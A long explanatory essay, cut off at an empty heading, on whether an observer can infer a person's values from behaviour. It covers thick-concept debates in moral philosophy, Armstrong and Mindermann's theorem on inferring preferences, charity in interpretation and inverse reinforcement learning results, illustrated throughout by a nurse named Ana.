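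The interpreter can also give her a reason to go. He might tell her that an exhausted nurse is poor company, which she could accept or reject. The predictor might discover that hearing this makes her 20 per cent more likely to take leave. He could then use it to influence her, but he wouldn't know why it mattered to her or whether she was right to be persuaded. His predictions would be enough for planning a rota, but not for a friend who wanted to talk with her about whether she was working too hard.

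To know what nursing means to Ana, the interpreter had to learn about her mother and understand why that night mattered. He may have drawn on his own experience of being frightened or alone. He didn't have to become devoted to patients himself, and he might prefer office work.

### Hermeneutics and AI

In 2026, the Harvard researcher Behrooz Razeghi published two papers that apply this tradition to AI. The first, *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, is about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values and intentions. Following Gadamer's account of application, Razeghi argues that principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm" don't determine what to do in every case, so someone has to interpret them.

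The evidence comes from a study by Buyl and colleagues of the data developers use to train models on people's preferences. For each comparison, an annotator, who may be a person or another model, marks one of two responses as better. They found that in a large share of the comparisons, the stated principles either conflicted or didn't favour either response. Annotators also sometimes disagreed when all the relevant principles favoured the same response. The label shows which response the annotator preferred, but not which principle the annotator put first. An observer who had only the labels would therefore face the same problem as one who had only Ana's refusals.

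Razeghi also compares two ways of testing a model. Testers can evaluate it on a fixed set of responses that someone else wrote, or they can evaluate the responses it generates itself. The average amount of misalignment they measure can differ between the two by at most

|R_gen − R_disc| ≤ 2 L_max TV(P, Q)

R_gen is the average misalignment score for the model's own responses, R_disc is the average for the fixed set, and L_max is the worst possible score. TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. If a bad response scores 1, a good one scores 0 and the distance is 0.1, the bound allows the two rates of bad responses to differ by up to 20 percentage points. For scores that can't be negative, the bound is twice as large as it needs to be, so the real maximum here is 10 points.

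The same problem can arise with people. If a form offers Ana only a week's leave or none, her answer won't show that she would have liked five separate afternoons. But the bound applies to any score of this kind, whether or not interpretation is involved, and Razeghi says it doesn't model interpretation itself. The bound gives testers a reason to look at what a model does when it can respond freely, but it doesn't show how to infer values from those responses or whether an observer would need to share those values.

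The second paper, on co-interpretation, is about people who use language models to interpret texts, for example in law or education. Razeghi treats a model's output as a candidate reading that a person has to check and take responsibility for. For important decisions, the paper proposes that the people involved and the model produce several interpretations, record the assumptions behind each, and compare them with the evidence. They then choose one, keep any disagreement on record, and name the person who authorised the decision. If a hospital used this procedure to ask a model why Ana keeps refusing leave, it would compare devotion, loneliness and pressure as possible explanations, and a named manager would have to answer for the choice. This could help prevent the mistake of the devoted nurse who assumed that Ana shared his motive, but Razeghi reports no experiment that tests whether it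 does.

The paper also reserves the word "understanding" for human beings who belong to a historical tradition. In support, Razeghi cites Pinell, who argues from Gadamer's work that language models lack a grounding in the world, genuine understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition. A lack of genuine understanding can't be evidence that models don't understand, because that is the point in dispute. The other three may well be real differences between models and people, but neither paper tests whether a system that lacks them is any worse at working out what a person values.

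## Whether an outsider can apply a value to new cases

Suppose Ana calls one colleague loyal for working through a flu outbreak and another disloyal for going on holiday during it. An observer who has collected a hundred of these verdicts wants to predict what she will say about a nurse who leaves to look after her own father. John McDowell's 1981 argument implies that the observer can't do this reliably just by comparing the new case with the old ones, and that he also has to understand what Ana admires in the people she calls loyal.

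"Loyal", like "lewd", is a thick concept, which describes as well as evaluates. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", give little idea of what a thing is like, whereas calling a nurse loyal conveys that she stood by someone, usually at some personal sacrifice. Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985, and philosophers have since used such concepts to test McDowell's argument.

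### McDowell's argument

McDowell was writing against non-cognitivists, who hold that value judgements mainly express attitudes rather than beliefs about the world. One of them, R. M. Hare, thought that a word like "loyal" combines a neutral description with an expression of approval, and that the description determines what the word applies to. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* illustrates this kind of view with a tribe that the philosopher Allan Gibbard invented. When members of the tribe see someone kill an outsider in the face of danger, they conclude that the act is "gopa" and then glory in it. A visitor who noticed what these killings had in common could use "gopa" correctly without seeing anything glorious in them.

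McDowell denied that every evaluative word works like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument as two premises and a conclusion. Applied to "loyal", they are:

1. If "loyal" could be separated into an approving attitude and a neutral description that fits exactly the acts people call loyal, an outsider could learn which acts those are without understanding what people admire in them.
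2. An outsider could not learn this.
3. So "loyal" can't be separated in this way.

Someone who has learned which acts are loyal can apply the word correctly to new cases and notice their own mistakes, not just repeat Ana's hundred verdicts.

The second premise is the controversial one. Croom defends it with the example of a man in a hospital who slaps crying babies so that he can read in peace. He shows strength and determination in the face of conflict, but nobody would call him courageous. If a non-cognitivist adds that the determination must be appropriate, the outsider has to know what counts as appropriate, which is itself an evaluation. But the example rules out only a crude description of courage. A description that also required accepting some danger to oneself would exclude the man without evaluating anything.

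*Thick Evaluation* (Kirchin 2017) gives an example that is harder to fix. Refusing to share chocolate with a small child who badly wants it might be cruel. If the chocolate would rot her teeth, refusing might be kind. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing it might be kinder. Each new fact can reverse the verdict, and the list of such facts has no obvious end. Loyalty on Ana's ward could be similar. A nurse who keeps quiet about a colleague's mistake may be loyal, unless the mistake harmed a patient. If the colleague has already told the patient's family, keeping quiet may be loyal again.

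If such reversals never end, loyal acts may have nothing in common that anyone could state in neutral terms, even though people who use the word can see that they belong together. Philosophers call a class like this shapeless. An observer who compared acts only by their neutral features would be looking for a pattern that didn't exist.

Kirchin agrees with McDowell that thick concepts can't be separated into descriptive and evaluative parts, but he doesn't think examples like the chocolate one prove it. If there were 20,005 ways of being kind, a diligent outsider could in principle list them all, so the argument works only if there are infinitely many. The only reason Kirchin can find to believe this is the conviction that neutral terms can't capture kindness, which is the point in dispute.

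He defends the weaker claim that an outsider could never be sure her list was complete, whereas people who use "kind" every day are usually confident applying it to new cases. He admits that this isn't conclusive. This uncertainty also matters less to an observer who only wants to predict Ana's verdicts and could be right nearly every time without being sure his list was complete.

### Replies from Hare and Blackburn

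Hare thought that an outsider could apply a value to new cases. *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg, 2007) quotes a passage in which he imagines a hard-bitten man who can recognise the qualities that people call kind but doesn't esteem them. If this man came across a woman whose qualities were slightly different but very similar, Hare thought, he could predict without difficulty that people who esteem kindness would call her kind too.

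Blomberg objects that Hare simply assumes the qualities are neutral. Hare also relies on the hard-bitten observer knowing which similarities count. Two nurses who each keep quiet about a colleague's mistake are very similar, but Ana might call only one of them loyal. To predict this, the observer has to know what matters to people like Ana, and Hare doesn't explain how the observer could know that without some understanding of why they esteem loyalty.

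Simon Blackburn, another non-cognitivist, accepts that an outsider could be unable to apply some words correctly to new cases. He sees "no a priori reason to expect there to be a unifying feature" in everything that people react to in the same way. One of his examples is "funny". Someone with no sense of humour might never find a neutral feature that puns, pratfalls and impressions share, because there may not be one. Amusement could still be a reaction rather than the perception of a special kind of fact.

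McDowell argued that without a neutral pattern, non-cognitivists would have trouble distinguishing applying an evaluative word from merely "sounding off". Blackburn answers that people can be consistent in a looser way. The things they approve of needn't all be of one kind, but they should worry if they react differently to two cases and can't find a relevant difference between them.

This is a good defence of non-cognitivism, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to predict Ana's verdicts without understanding them. Blackburn's view that many thick concepts do have a neutral pattern helps him more. For example, people who call someone courageous usually approve of her for overcoming dangers that would daunt others. Blackburn also thinks a word with a neutral pattern is easier to teach, which is a reason to expect most words to have one. If he is right, an outsider might learn to apply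 "courageous" but not "funny", and the observer would have to find out which of the two words "loyal" resembles.

### Learning from a limited number of examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith also based an argument on how people learn words. Children hear adults call a limited number of people "loyal" and then apply the word to others, mostly as adults would. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued that if loyal acts had no pattern that could be described in neutral terms, no finite set of examples could teach anyone to apply the word to new cases.

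Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts are enough to describe any act. They allow 1,048,576 combinations, so someone who has heard whether a value word applies to 500 of them has heard verdicts on less than 0.05 per cent. If the verdicts followed no pattern, she could infer nothing about the rest. Yet people who learned the word from different examples largely agree about new cases.

McDowell's defenders can reply that there is a pattern, but an evaluative one. Kirchin takes this view, holding that kindness itself is what connects all kind acts. This fits how confidently people use the word "kind", but it doesn't explain how a child gets from what she sees and hears to recognising kindness.

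Jonathan Dancy suggested how an outsider might apply a value to new cases. According to Blomberg, Dancy argued that it is at least possible to learn a shapeless concept, because neural networks can classify things without following a rule that anyone could state. He also appealed to prototype theories, according to which people classify things by their resemblance to typical examples.

But Dancy's suggestion raises a problem for McDowell's second premise. If a network learned to pick out loyal acts from neutral descriptions alone, an outsider would have succeeded. Loyal acts would then have a neutral pattern, though one too complicated for anyone to put into words. People can use a word without knowing what unites the things it applies to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* compares water and H2O, which are the same substance even though neither concept contains the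 other.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument also has a gap, because it gives a good reason to think that a pattern exists, but not that every observer could find it from the examples he is likely to see. A child who learns "loyal" has already wanted a friend to take her side, and has probably felt let down when the friend didn't. These experiences make some ways of grouping the examples seem more natural to her than others, so a few dozen may be enough. An observer without these experiences might need millions of examples, or might settle on a different rule that fits every case so far but gives the wrong answer on the next.

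### Whether condemnation is part of what "lewd" means

In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), Pekka Väyrynen questions an assumption that McDowell's followers share, that thick words are evaluative in meaning. He thinks that "lewd" conveys condemnation through the way people use it, and that the condemnation isn't part of its meaning. As a rough comparison, someone who says that some of the nurses arrived on time usually conveys that others were late, but "some" doesn't mean "not all". On Väyrynen's view, a person who finds nothing wrong with sexual display can know everything that "lewd" means, though she has little reason to use the word.

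Kirchin replies that the meaning of a concept develops from the whole range of its uses. People who discuss wine sometimes call it "sweet" as praise and sometimes as criticism. Kirchin thinks this potential to praise or criticise belongs to the concept, even when someone uses it to do neither. He and Väyrynen disagree about how much of a word's use counts as its meaning, and they could still disagree even if they made the same predictions about what Ana would call disloyal.

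Väyrynen's approach suggests another reason why neutral definitions keep failing. How offensive a remark has to be to count as rude may depend on the occasion, and generosity can concern money, time or emotional support. No single neutral paraphrase would then work in every context, even if the words' meanings contained no evaluation. But an outsider would still have to work out the standard for each occasion. To judge whether a joke at a funeral is rude, he would need some idea of what the mourners care about. So even if Väyrynen is right about what "rude" means, the outsider may be unable to apply the word.

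Stephan Burton's analysis of "selfish" also separates the two issues. He thinks the word means something like "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". Not every instance counts, so an outsider who understands putting oneself first still can't tell which acts are selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the concept could have separable parts even if McDowell is right about the outsider. Philosophers of language care most about whether the parts can be separated, but Ana's observer only needs to know whether he can apply the word.

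### Grasping the point without accepting it

McDowell's outsider doesn't share the community's admiration for loyal people and hasn't even tried to make sense of it. McDowell saw no problem with merely not sharing the admiration, remarking that "there need be no difficulty about that". So Hare wasn't contradicting McDowell when he insisted that one can recognise kindness without esteeming it.

Williams, who supported McDowell's argument, held that an insightful anthropologist can learn to anticipate how people use a concept without holding their values, but that she must also "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point". To study a community that uses the word "chaste", for example, she would have to imagine accepting its sexual morality, at least while working out what the word applies to. Williams said he had first heard a related idea from Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch in the 1950s, that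 a person might be unable to pick up an evaluative concept without sharing its "evaluative interest". Kirchin notes that sharing this interest could mean sharing the specific evaluation or only some broader concern behind it.

Blomberg complains that McDowell's supporters haven't explained how grasping the point of an evaluation differs from accepting it. If the anthropologist only learns which neutral features people respond to, she is the outsider they expect to fail at applying the value to new cases. If she does more than that, they need to explain what else she does.

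According to Kirchin, an outsider applies a value to new cases by using evaluative concepts of her own. He imagines an anthropologist who already has the concept of taboo and visits two communities. The first applies it to different foods and activities but otherwise uses it much as she does. The second has a concept Kirchin calls "schmaboo". It applies only to what physically disabled people do, and never after dark, and schmaboo acts are punishable by death.

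The outsider would presumably reject this concept, but Kirchin thinks she could still learn to apply it. She has her own ideas about blame and unacceptable conduct, so she can work out what the community is condemning and when. Kirchin calls this appreciating the point of a concept, as opposed to sincerely holding the evaluation. Imagination and pretence help her do this, much as simulation theorists would expect, though he leaves the details to the philosophy of mind.

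Understanding a concept in this way also does not prevent her from criticising it. Blackburn argued that someone who criticises the way people call women "cute" needs to separate the description of how the women dress and behave from the approval. Kirchin replies that the critic can use other evaluative concepts, for example by pointing out that using the concept is unkind or leads to people being hurt.

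His account is plausible for human observers, but it rests on his doubt that an anthropologist could understand another society using only concepts like "table" and "chair", plus bare approval and disapproval. He gives no evidence from anyone who has tried. His account also doesn't cover an agent with no evaluative concepts like ours, such as one that wants only paperclips.

### A dispute over a show

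Imagine that a town council is deciding whether a cabaret show is lewd. A reporter who covers the meetings sees nothing wrong with sexual display and would never call anything lewd herself. She has seen the councillors accept a nude scene in a tragedy but object to a fully dressed comedian's gestures. From their arguments, she has worked out that they care less about bare skin than about whether a performer invites the audience to leer. When one councillor calls a breastfeeding scene lewd, she realises, before his colleagues object, that he is stretching the word. She could probably predict how they would vote on a show unlike any they had discussed.

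The reporter applies "lewd" to new cases as its users would without adopting the value behind it, just as an unbeliever can learn what counts as blasphemy. But she differs from McDowell's outsider because she knows what it is like to be embarrassed and to want some things kept private, so she can imagine minding the show much more than she does. Her success might come from being able to imagine this, or just from attending council meetings for years.

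Researchers could distinguish between these two explanations by giving the council's past decisions to two kinds of observer and asking both to predict the council's verdicts on new shows. The first would be people like the reporter, who reject the concept but know what the councillors object to. The second would be a program trained only on neutral descriptions of the clothing, movements, words and audience at each show, with a meaningless label in place of "lewd". The new shows should include some that closely resemble condemned ones but lack whatever the councillors object to, and some that look innocent but have it. Researchers should compare each observer's accuracy with how often the councillors agree with one another, since an observer can't be expected to agree with them more than that.

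If the program became as accurate as the reporters when given more examples, McDowell's second premise would be false for "lewd", at least over the range of shows tested. If its accuracy levelled off well below theirs, that would be evidence that an observer needs to grasp the point of the concept, although a better program might still match them. If even the reporters did badly, and only people who condemned lewdness could predict the verdicts, the observer would have to adopt the value. McDowell, Williams and Kirchin don't expect that result. A language model would not cleanly test the second kind of observer, because its training text includes people's explanations of what they find lewd and why.

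Ana's observer has only a hundred verdicts. Even if a million would eventually let him do without understanding them, he would learn more by asking her why she blames the colleague who went on holiday. If she says the others had to cover his shifts while they were ill themselves, the observer has a reason to ask who will cover for the nurse who is leaving to look after her father.

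## What observer and observed must already have in common

If Ana says she blames her colleague because the others had to cover his shifts, the observer will probably believe her. He assumes that people usually tell the truth when they explain themselves, and usually want what they keep choosing. The methods in the earlier sections all rely on assumptions like these. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't derive such assumptions from behaviour alone, however much of it he sees.

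### Any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R, which says what she values, and a planner p, which turns what she values into what she does. The planner includes her reasoning, her habits and all her biases. Ana's policy π is the planner's output when R is its input:

π = p(R)

The observer wants to know R, Ana's reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann make his task as easy as they can by supposing that he already knows her whole policy π, so he can predict what she would do in every possible situation. They then prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function.

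To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. For example, suppose someone claims that Ana cares only about collecting stamps. If her planner makes her decline leave no matter what she values, the claim fits everything she does.

Watching the target in new environments doesn't help the observer here, because π already covers every environment. It could help narrow down the reward function if the target were perfectly rational. Averaging doesn't help either. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) handles the ambiguity that remains when the planner is known by averaging over the reward functions that fit. When the planner is unknown, every reward function fits, including the negative of each one, so the average is zero.

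A program that acts on Ana's behalf has no safe option either. Suppose a day on the ward is worth 1 to her if she loves it and −1 if she hates it, and a day at home is worth 0. If the program always sends her to work or always keeps her at home, she may be 1 a day worse off than with the better choice. If it does each half of the time, she is 0.5 a day worse off whether she loves the ward or hates it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a similar general result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever the program does, some reward function makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

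### Four descriptions of the same nurse

Most planners that fit Ana's behaviour are too contrived to take seriously, but a few are very simple. Two of these are the greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its opposite, which always takes the action with the lowest. The table gives three pairs of planner and reward function that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, and a fourth that reverses whichever description of Ana the observer thinks is sensible.

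| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and values each of her actions for its own sake |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she most dislikes |
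| Sensible planner, reversed | Sensible reward function, reversed | She wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always works against it |

To reverse a planner, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Running the reversed planner on the reversed reward function therefore cancels out:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Two nurses with opposite values could behave identically. The first is perfectly rational and loves her ward. The second hates it and is perfectly anti-rational, so she always picks the option that serves her worst. Both decline ordinary leave and a trip with friends. If the ward closes, the first stays at home because there is nobody to look after, and the second stays at home because going in would no longer make her miserable. Asking them doesn't help, because answering is also an action. The second nurse would say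 she loves the ward, because the truth might get her a transfer, which would be better for her.

Nobody would believe the second description of a real nurse. But the observer rejects it because he already assumes that people aren't like that, an assumption he could not have got from watching Ana.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the theory. They show that preferring simplicity doesn't rule out the strange pairs.

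A short program can recover Ana's policy from any pair that fits her by applying the planner to the reward function. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few more lines of code can also turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. Suppose the shortest program for her policy π is a million bits long and each conversion, in either direction, adds at most 100 bits. Then every pair that fits takes at least 999,900 bits and every degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100, so the degenerate pairs are within 200 bits of the simplest pair that fits.

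The fourth pair takes two minus signs to construct, so it is about as simple as the sensible pair it reverses.

These results hold only for what Armstrong and Mindermann call a reasonable computer language, one that can express the conversions briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible description of Ana was a single symbol, but they would have to know that description first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the outcome much. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't either, because you can use one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

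So far this shows that the degenerate pairs are simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex. One reason is that a sensible pair has to specify exactly how biased a person is, and in what circumstances. For example, in a study by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of those people would have to include that difference. Another reason is that people disagree about what is rational. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently, and some people changed their minds about which choice in an experiment was rational after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple method for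 finding the sensible pair.

If they are right, a preference for simplicity actively favours the wrong answer. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, so if the sensible pair were only 50 bits longer than a degenerate one, it would start out about a million billion times less probable. Since both pairs predict the same behaviour, no observation would change those odds.

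The conjecture is open to doubt. Disagreement about rationality shows that people's judgements vary, but not that the best description of a person is long. The shortest program for Ana's policy might represent what she wants and how she plans, since her brain presumably does something similar, and it might then take only a few bits to point to those parts. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't settle what Ana values, because the degenerate pairs would still be among the simplest and the sensible pair would still be tied with its reverse.

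### Normative assumptions

The theorem applies to people as much as to computers, yet people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. Some are about which reward functions are likely, such as that few nurses want their patients to die. Others are about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, such as that people get what they want more often than they would by chance.

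A child may well learn some of these assumptions by observing her parents. But to learn from their praise and scolding, she must already treat a smile as a sign that someone is pleased. The theorem shows that a learner has to start with some assumption of this kind, but it doesn't show which ones people are born with.

Sharing a normative assumption is different from sharing a value. The manager who wants cheap cover and the friend who wants Ana to rest can both assume that she usually acts on what she wants and that exhaustion is unpleasant for her. They will then draw the same conclusions about her. Ana's sister, by contrast, might value nursing exactly as Ana does but think that most people work from habit, and so see no devotion in Ana's refusals.

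Normative assumptions aren't purely factual either. Consider someone who smokes every day, wishes she could stop and regrets every cigarette. An observer who says that she values her health and gives in to temptation is treating her regret, rather than her smoking, as evidence of her values. Another might say that she values smoking and fakes regret for her family. The two observers can agree about everything she does and says. To choose between their explanations, an observer has to judge what counts as a mistake for her. That judgment goes beyond prediction, but it doesn't require him to want to give up cigarettes himself.

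### Davidson and Lewis on charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion by thinking about how to interpret a stranger whose language nobody else knows. The interpreter could work out what the stranger's words meant if he knew what she believed, or what she believed if he knew what her words meant. He knows neither, so he has to start with an assumption, which Davidson called charity. He assumes that the stranger is mostly rational and mostly right, by his own standards of what is rational and true.

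In "Expressing Evaluations" (1984), Davidson extended the principle of charity to desires. Many combinations of belief and desire would explain an action, and to choose among them the interpreter has to rely on his own view of what is worth wanting. If an interpretation implies that nearly everything Ana wants is pointless, he has more reason to doubt the interpretation than to doubt Ana. Davidson also thought that disagreement needs a background of agreement. An observer who says that Ana takes duty too seriously has to agree with her about a great deal, including what a duty is, whether the patients are ill and whether illness is bad.

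Choices alone don't show whose values are stronger. But Davidson went on to argue in "Judging Interpersonal Interests" (1986) that anyone who attributes desires to other people has already used his own as a common measure, and so has a basis for comparing them.

David Lewis posed the problem more generally in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. One of his principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of his behaviour. Another, his version of charity, is that Karl should believe and want roughly what he ought to by our standards, allowing for the life he has had. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis explained why the first principle isn't enough. Perverse desires can fit a person's behaviour as well as ordinary ones if the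 interpreter pairs them with suitably perverse beliefs. His example is someone who wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, with strange beliefs in place of a strange planner.

Richard Grandy objected in 1973 that an interpreter shouldn't simply maximise agreement. If Ana has heard a rumour that the ward will close, the observer should expect her to believe it, even though he knows it is false. Grandy proposed that the interpreter should instead assume that the other person's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world much as his own are. Lewis's allowance for Karl's life history has a similar effect. With this change, the observer has to find Ana's values intelligible but doesn't have to share them.

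A harder objection is that an interpreter need not judge the target "by his own lights". If Yudkowsky's paperclip agent applied charity using its own values, it would conclude that Ana was trying to make paperclips and doing it very badly. It would do better to judge her by human standards, which it doesn't hold. Davidson could ask how it came to know those standards. The theorem gives his question some force, because the agent couldn't have derived them from human behaviour without first assuming something about humans. But its designers could have built that assumption in. The agent would then contain a standard that its designers share with Ana, and could use it without caring about anything they or Ana care about. So an interpreter needs a standard that suits the target, and for human interpreters that standard is usually their own.

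Charity can also hide differences. An observer who expects other people's values to make sense to him may keep reinterpreting Ana until hers do, like the devoted nurse who took Ana's loneliness for devotion. Davidson required only overall agreement, so he could accept that Ana differs from the observer on any particular point. But nobody has said how much agreement is enough, which makes the claim hard to test.

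Davidson and Lewis thought charity was part of what it means to have beliefs and desires, not just a useful guess. In their view, the anti-rational nurse is impossible rather than unlikely, and describing her as hating the ward misuses the word "hate". Armstrong and Mindermann don't need to take a side, since an observer has to bring the same assumption to Ana's behaviour whether or not Davidson and Lewis are right.

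### Telling the program about known biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program whose model of how an agent plans allows for false beliefs and temptation, as well as the random errors in the Boltzmann model.

They modelled temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so a person takes the $100. If both rewards are 30 days further away, the order reverses, since $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44. She therefore plans to wait for the $110, but on day 30 she takes the $100.

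In one example, a person sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Someone who foresees the temptation takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The program uses Bayes' rule to infer four things together from the agent's route: how much she likes each place, what she believes about which are open, how strongly she discounts the future and whether she foresees her own lapses.

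After seeing an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once, the program gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café. A version that didn't model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, 27 of them (54 per cent) said she preferred the café. That result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but it suggests that people don't just count choices. In another experiment, 120 people who knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had usually gone to the café rated temptation as the best explanation of her route. People without that background more often attributed her route to a false belief or a preference for one doughnut shop over another.

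These experiments don't refute the theorem. Evans and colleagues chose which biases to include in the program, and they judged its answers by whether people agreed. So they gave the program some of the normative assumptions that people share, then checked that it applied them as people do. This is useful, but it works only for the biases they included. If someone makes another kind of mistake, the program will attribute it to one of those biases or to the person's values.

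### Learning the planner from known rewards

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to do without a preset list of human biases. They give the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A program that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. With earlier data on other tasks he misjudged, and on what he wanted from them, the program could have learned that he underestimates how long things take.

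Shah and colleagues tested two methods on simulated agents moving around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and others were too confident or too cautious. The first method trained a neural network on 7,000 examples with known reward functions to learn the planner, then inferred the reward functions behind another 1,000. The second method had no known rewards. It began with a network trained to imitate a perfectly rational agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour. They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward an agent would collect if it acted on the inferred rewards.

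| Method | Average percentage of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume a perfectly rational agent | 67.0 |
| Assume a Boltzmann agent | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5 |
| Learn both, starting from a rational planner | 86.4 |
| Learn both, with no starting assumption | 2.6 |

The last row illustrates the theorem. The version with no initial assumption that agents are roughly rational inferred almost worthless rewards, yet it was the best at predicting what agents would do when the walls of the grid moved. For the perfectly rational agent, it predicted 72 per cent of actions correctly, against 64 per cent for the version that started from a rational planner. An observer who chose a method by its predictions would therefore have picked the one that inferred the agents' rewards least accurately.

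Shah and colleagues were disappointed with the learned planners, because a neural network plans only approximately. Working from the rational agent's behaviour, the program obtained 98 per cent of the maximum reward with an exact planning model and about 87 per cent with a learned one. But an exact model is better only if it matches the agent. With the same exact model, the program obtained only 9 per cent when the agent was rational apart from Boltzmann noise.

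Shah and colleagues' first method also assumes that an agent plans in the same way on every task, which they call a strong assumption. Ana, for example, may be realistic about bus timetables but unrealistic about how much the ward needs her. Someone also has to supply the known rewards. The observer can be fairly sure that Ana wants to catch the last bus home, but his confidence rests on a modest normative assumption. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) doesn't model the planner and instead trains a program directly on examples of behaviour paired with the reward functions behind them. This allows for many more kinds of mistake by the agent, but someone still has to say what the people in the examples wanted.

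### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biases like Ana's can help an observer infer a person's values, provided he knows what the biases are.

Suppose three nurses prefer declining leave to accepting it by 1, 2 and 3 points. If all three are perfectly rational, they decline every time, and the observer can't tell them apart. If they choose by the Boltzmann rule with β at 1, they decline about 73, 88 and 95 per cent of the time, and the observer can infer how strong each nurse's preference is from how often she accepts. Chan and colleagues prove that in some decision problems a rational agent's behaviour reveals nothing about which of the possible reward functions it has, while a Boltzmann agent's behaviour identifies the reward function completely. The observer still has to know β to infer the strength of a preference from these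 rates.

They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward function she had, so the program learned almost nothing about which it was. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and her behaviour gave the program about half of the information it needed to identify her reward function.

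The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When the program treated agents with systematic biases as rational apart from random noise, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one case, a short-sighted agent walked to a nearby reward because she couldn't see a better one farther away. The program treated this as evidence that the distant reward wasn't much better.

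Chan and colleagues found that the program often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it was wrong about how strong the bias was. All of this comes from simulations, and they explain that they couldn't have run the same test on people because nobody has independent access to a person's true reward function.

### How wrong the model can be

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how easily small errors in the planner cause large errors in the inferred values. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors the standard models can tolerate.

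If the observer models Ana as perfectly rational, he is not guaranteed to find her best policy when he is wrong in any way about how she chooses. With the Boltzmann model, he still finds it as long as her actual rule makes her best action the most likely one and gives every other action some chance. If he wants to rank all her possible policies correctly, the only mistake he can make with that model is a wrong value for β. None of the standard models guarantees that he will find even her best policy if he is wrong about the discount factor or about how actions lead to new situations.

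The trouble with the discount factor comes from potential shaping. In the earlier example, Ana gained 9 for going to the ward and lost 10 for going home the next day, which cancel out if her discount factor is 0.9. If it is 0.5, the round trip is worth 9 − (0.5 × 10) = 4. Suppose an observer who assumes 0.9 includes these amounts in his estimate because he calculates that they cancel out. Anyone who then uses the estimate to plan for Ana with the correct discount factor may send her to work on days when she would rather be at home.

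That result covers only whether the observer gets the answer exactly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured how wrong the observer could be, using a distance between reward functions that is zero when they rank all policies in the same order. They concluded that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. In a longer study later that year, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they added that researchers will never realistically eliminate errors in the model, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

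Chan and colleagues' finding that a roughly correct model is often good enough sounds much more optimistic, but they averaged over simulated cases, whereas Skalse and Abate count a model as safe only if it works for every reward function the target might have. An observer who can rule out some reward functions beforehand may be safer than the worst case suggests. For example, if the observer knows that only one kind of event matters to the target, a wrong discount factor does no harm, because it doesn't affect which policy is best. So an assumption about what people are likely to value can sometimes make up for a mistake about how they plan.

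### Looking inside the planner

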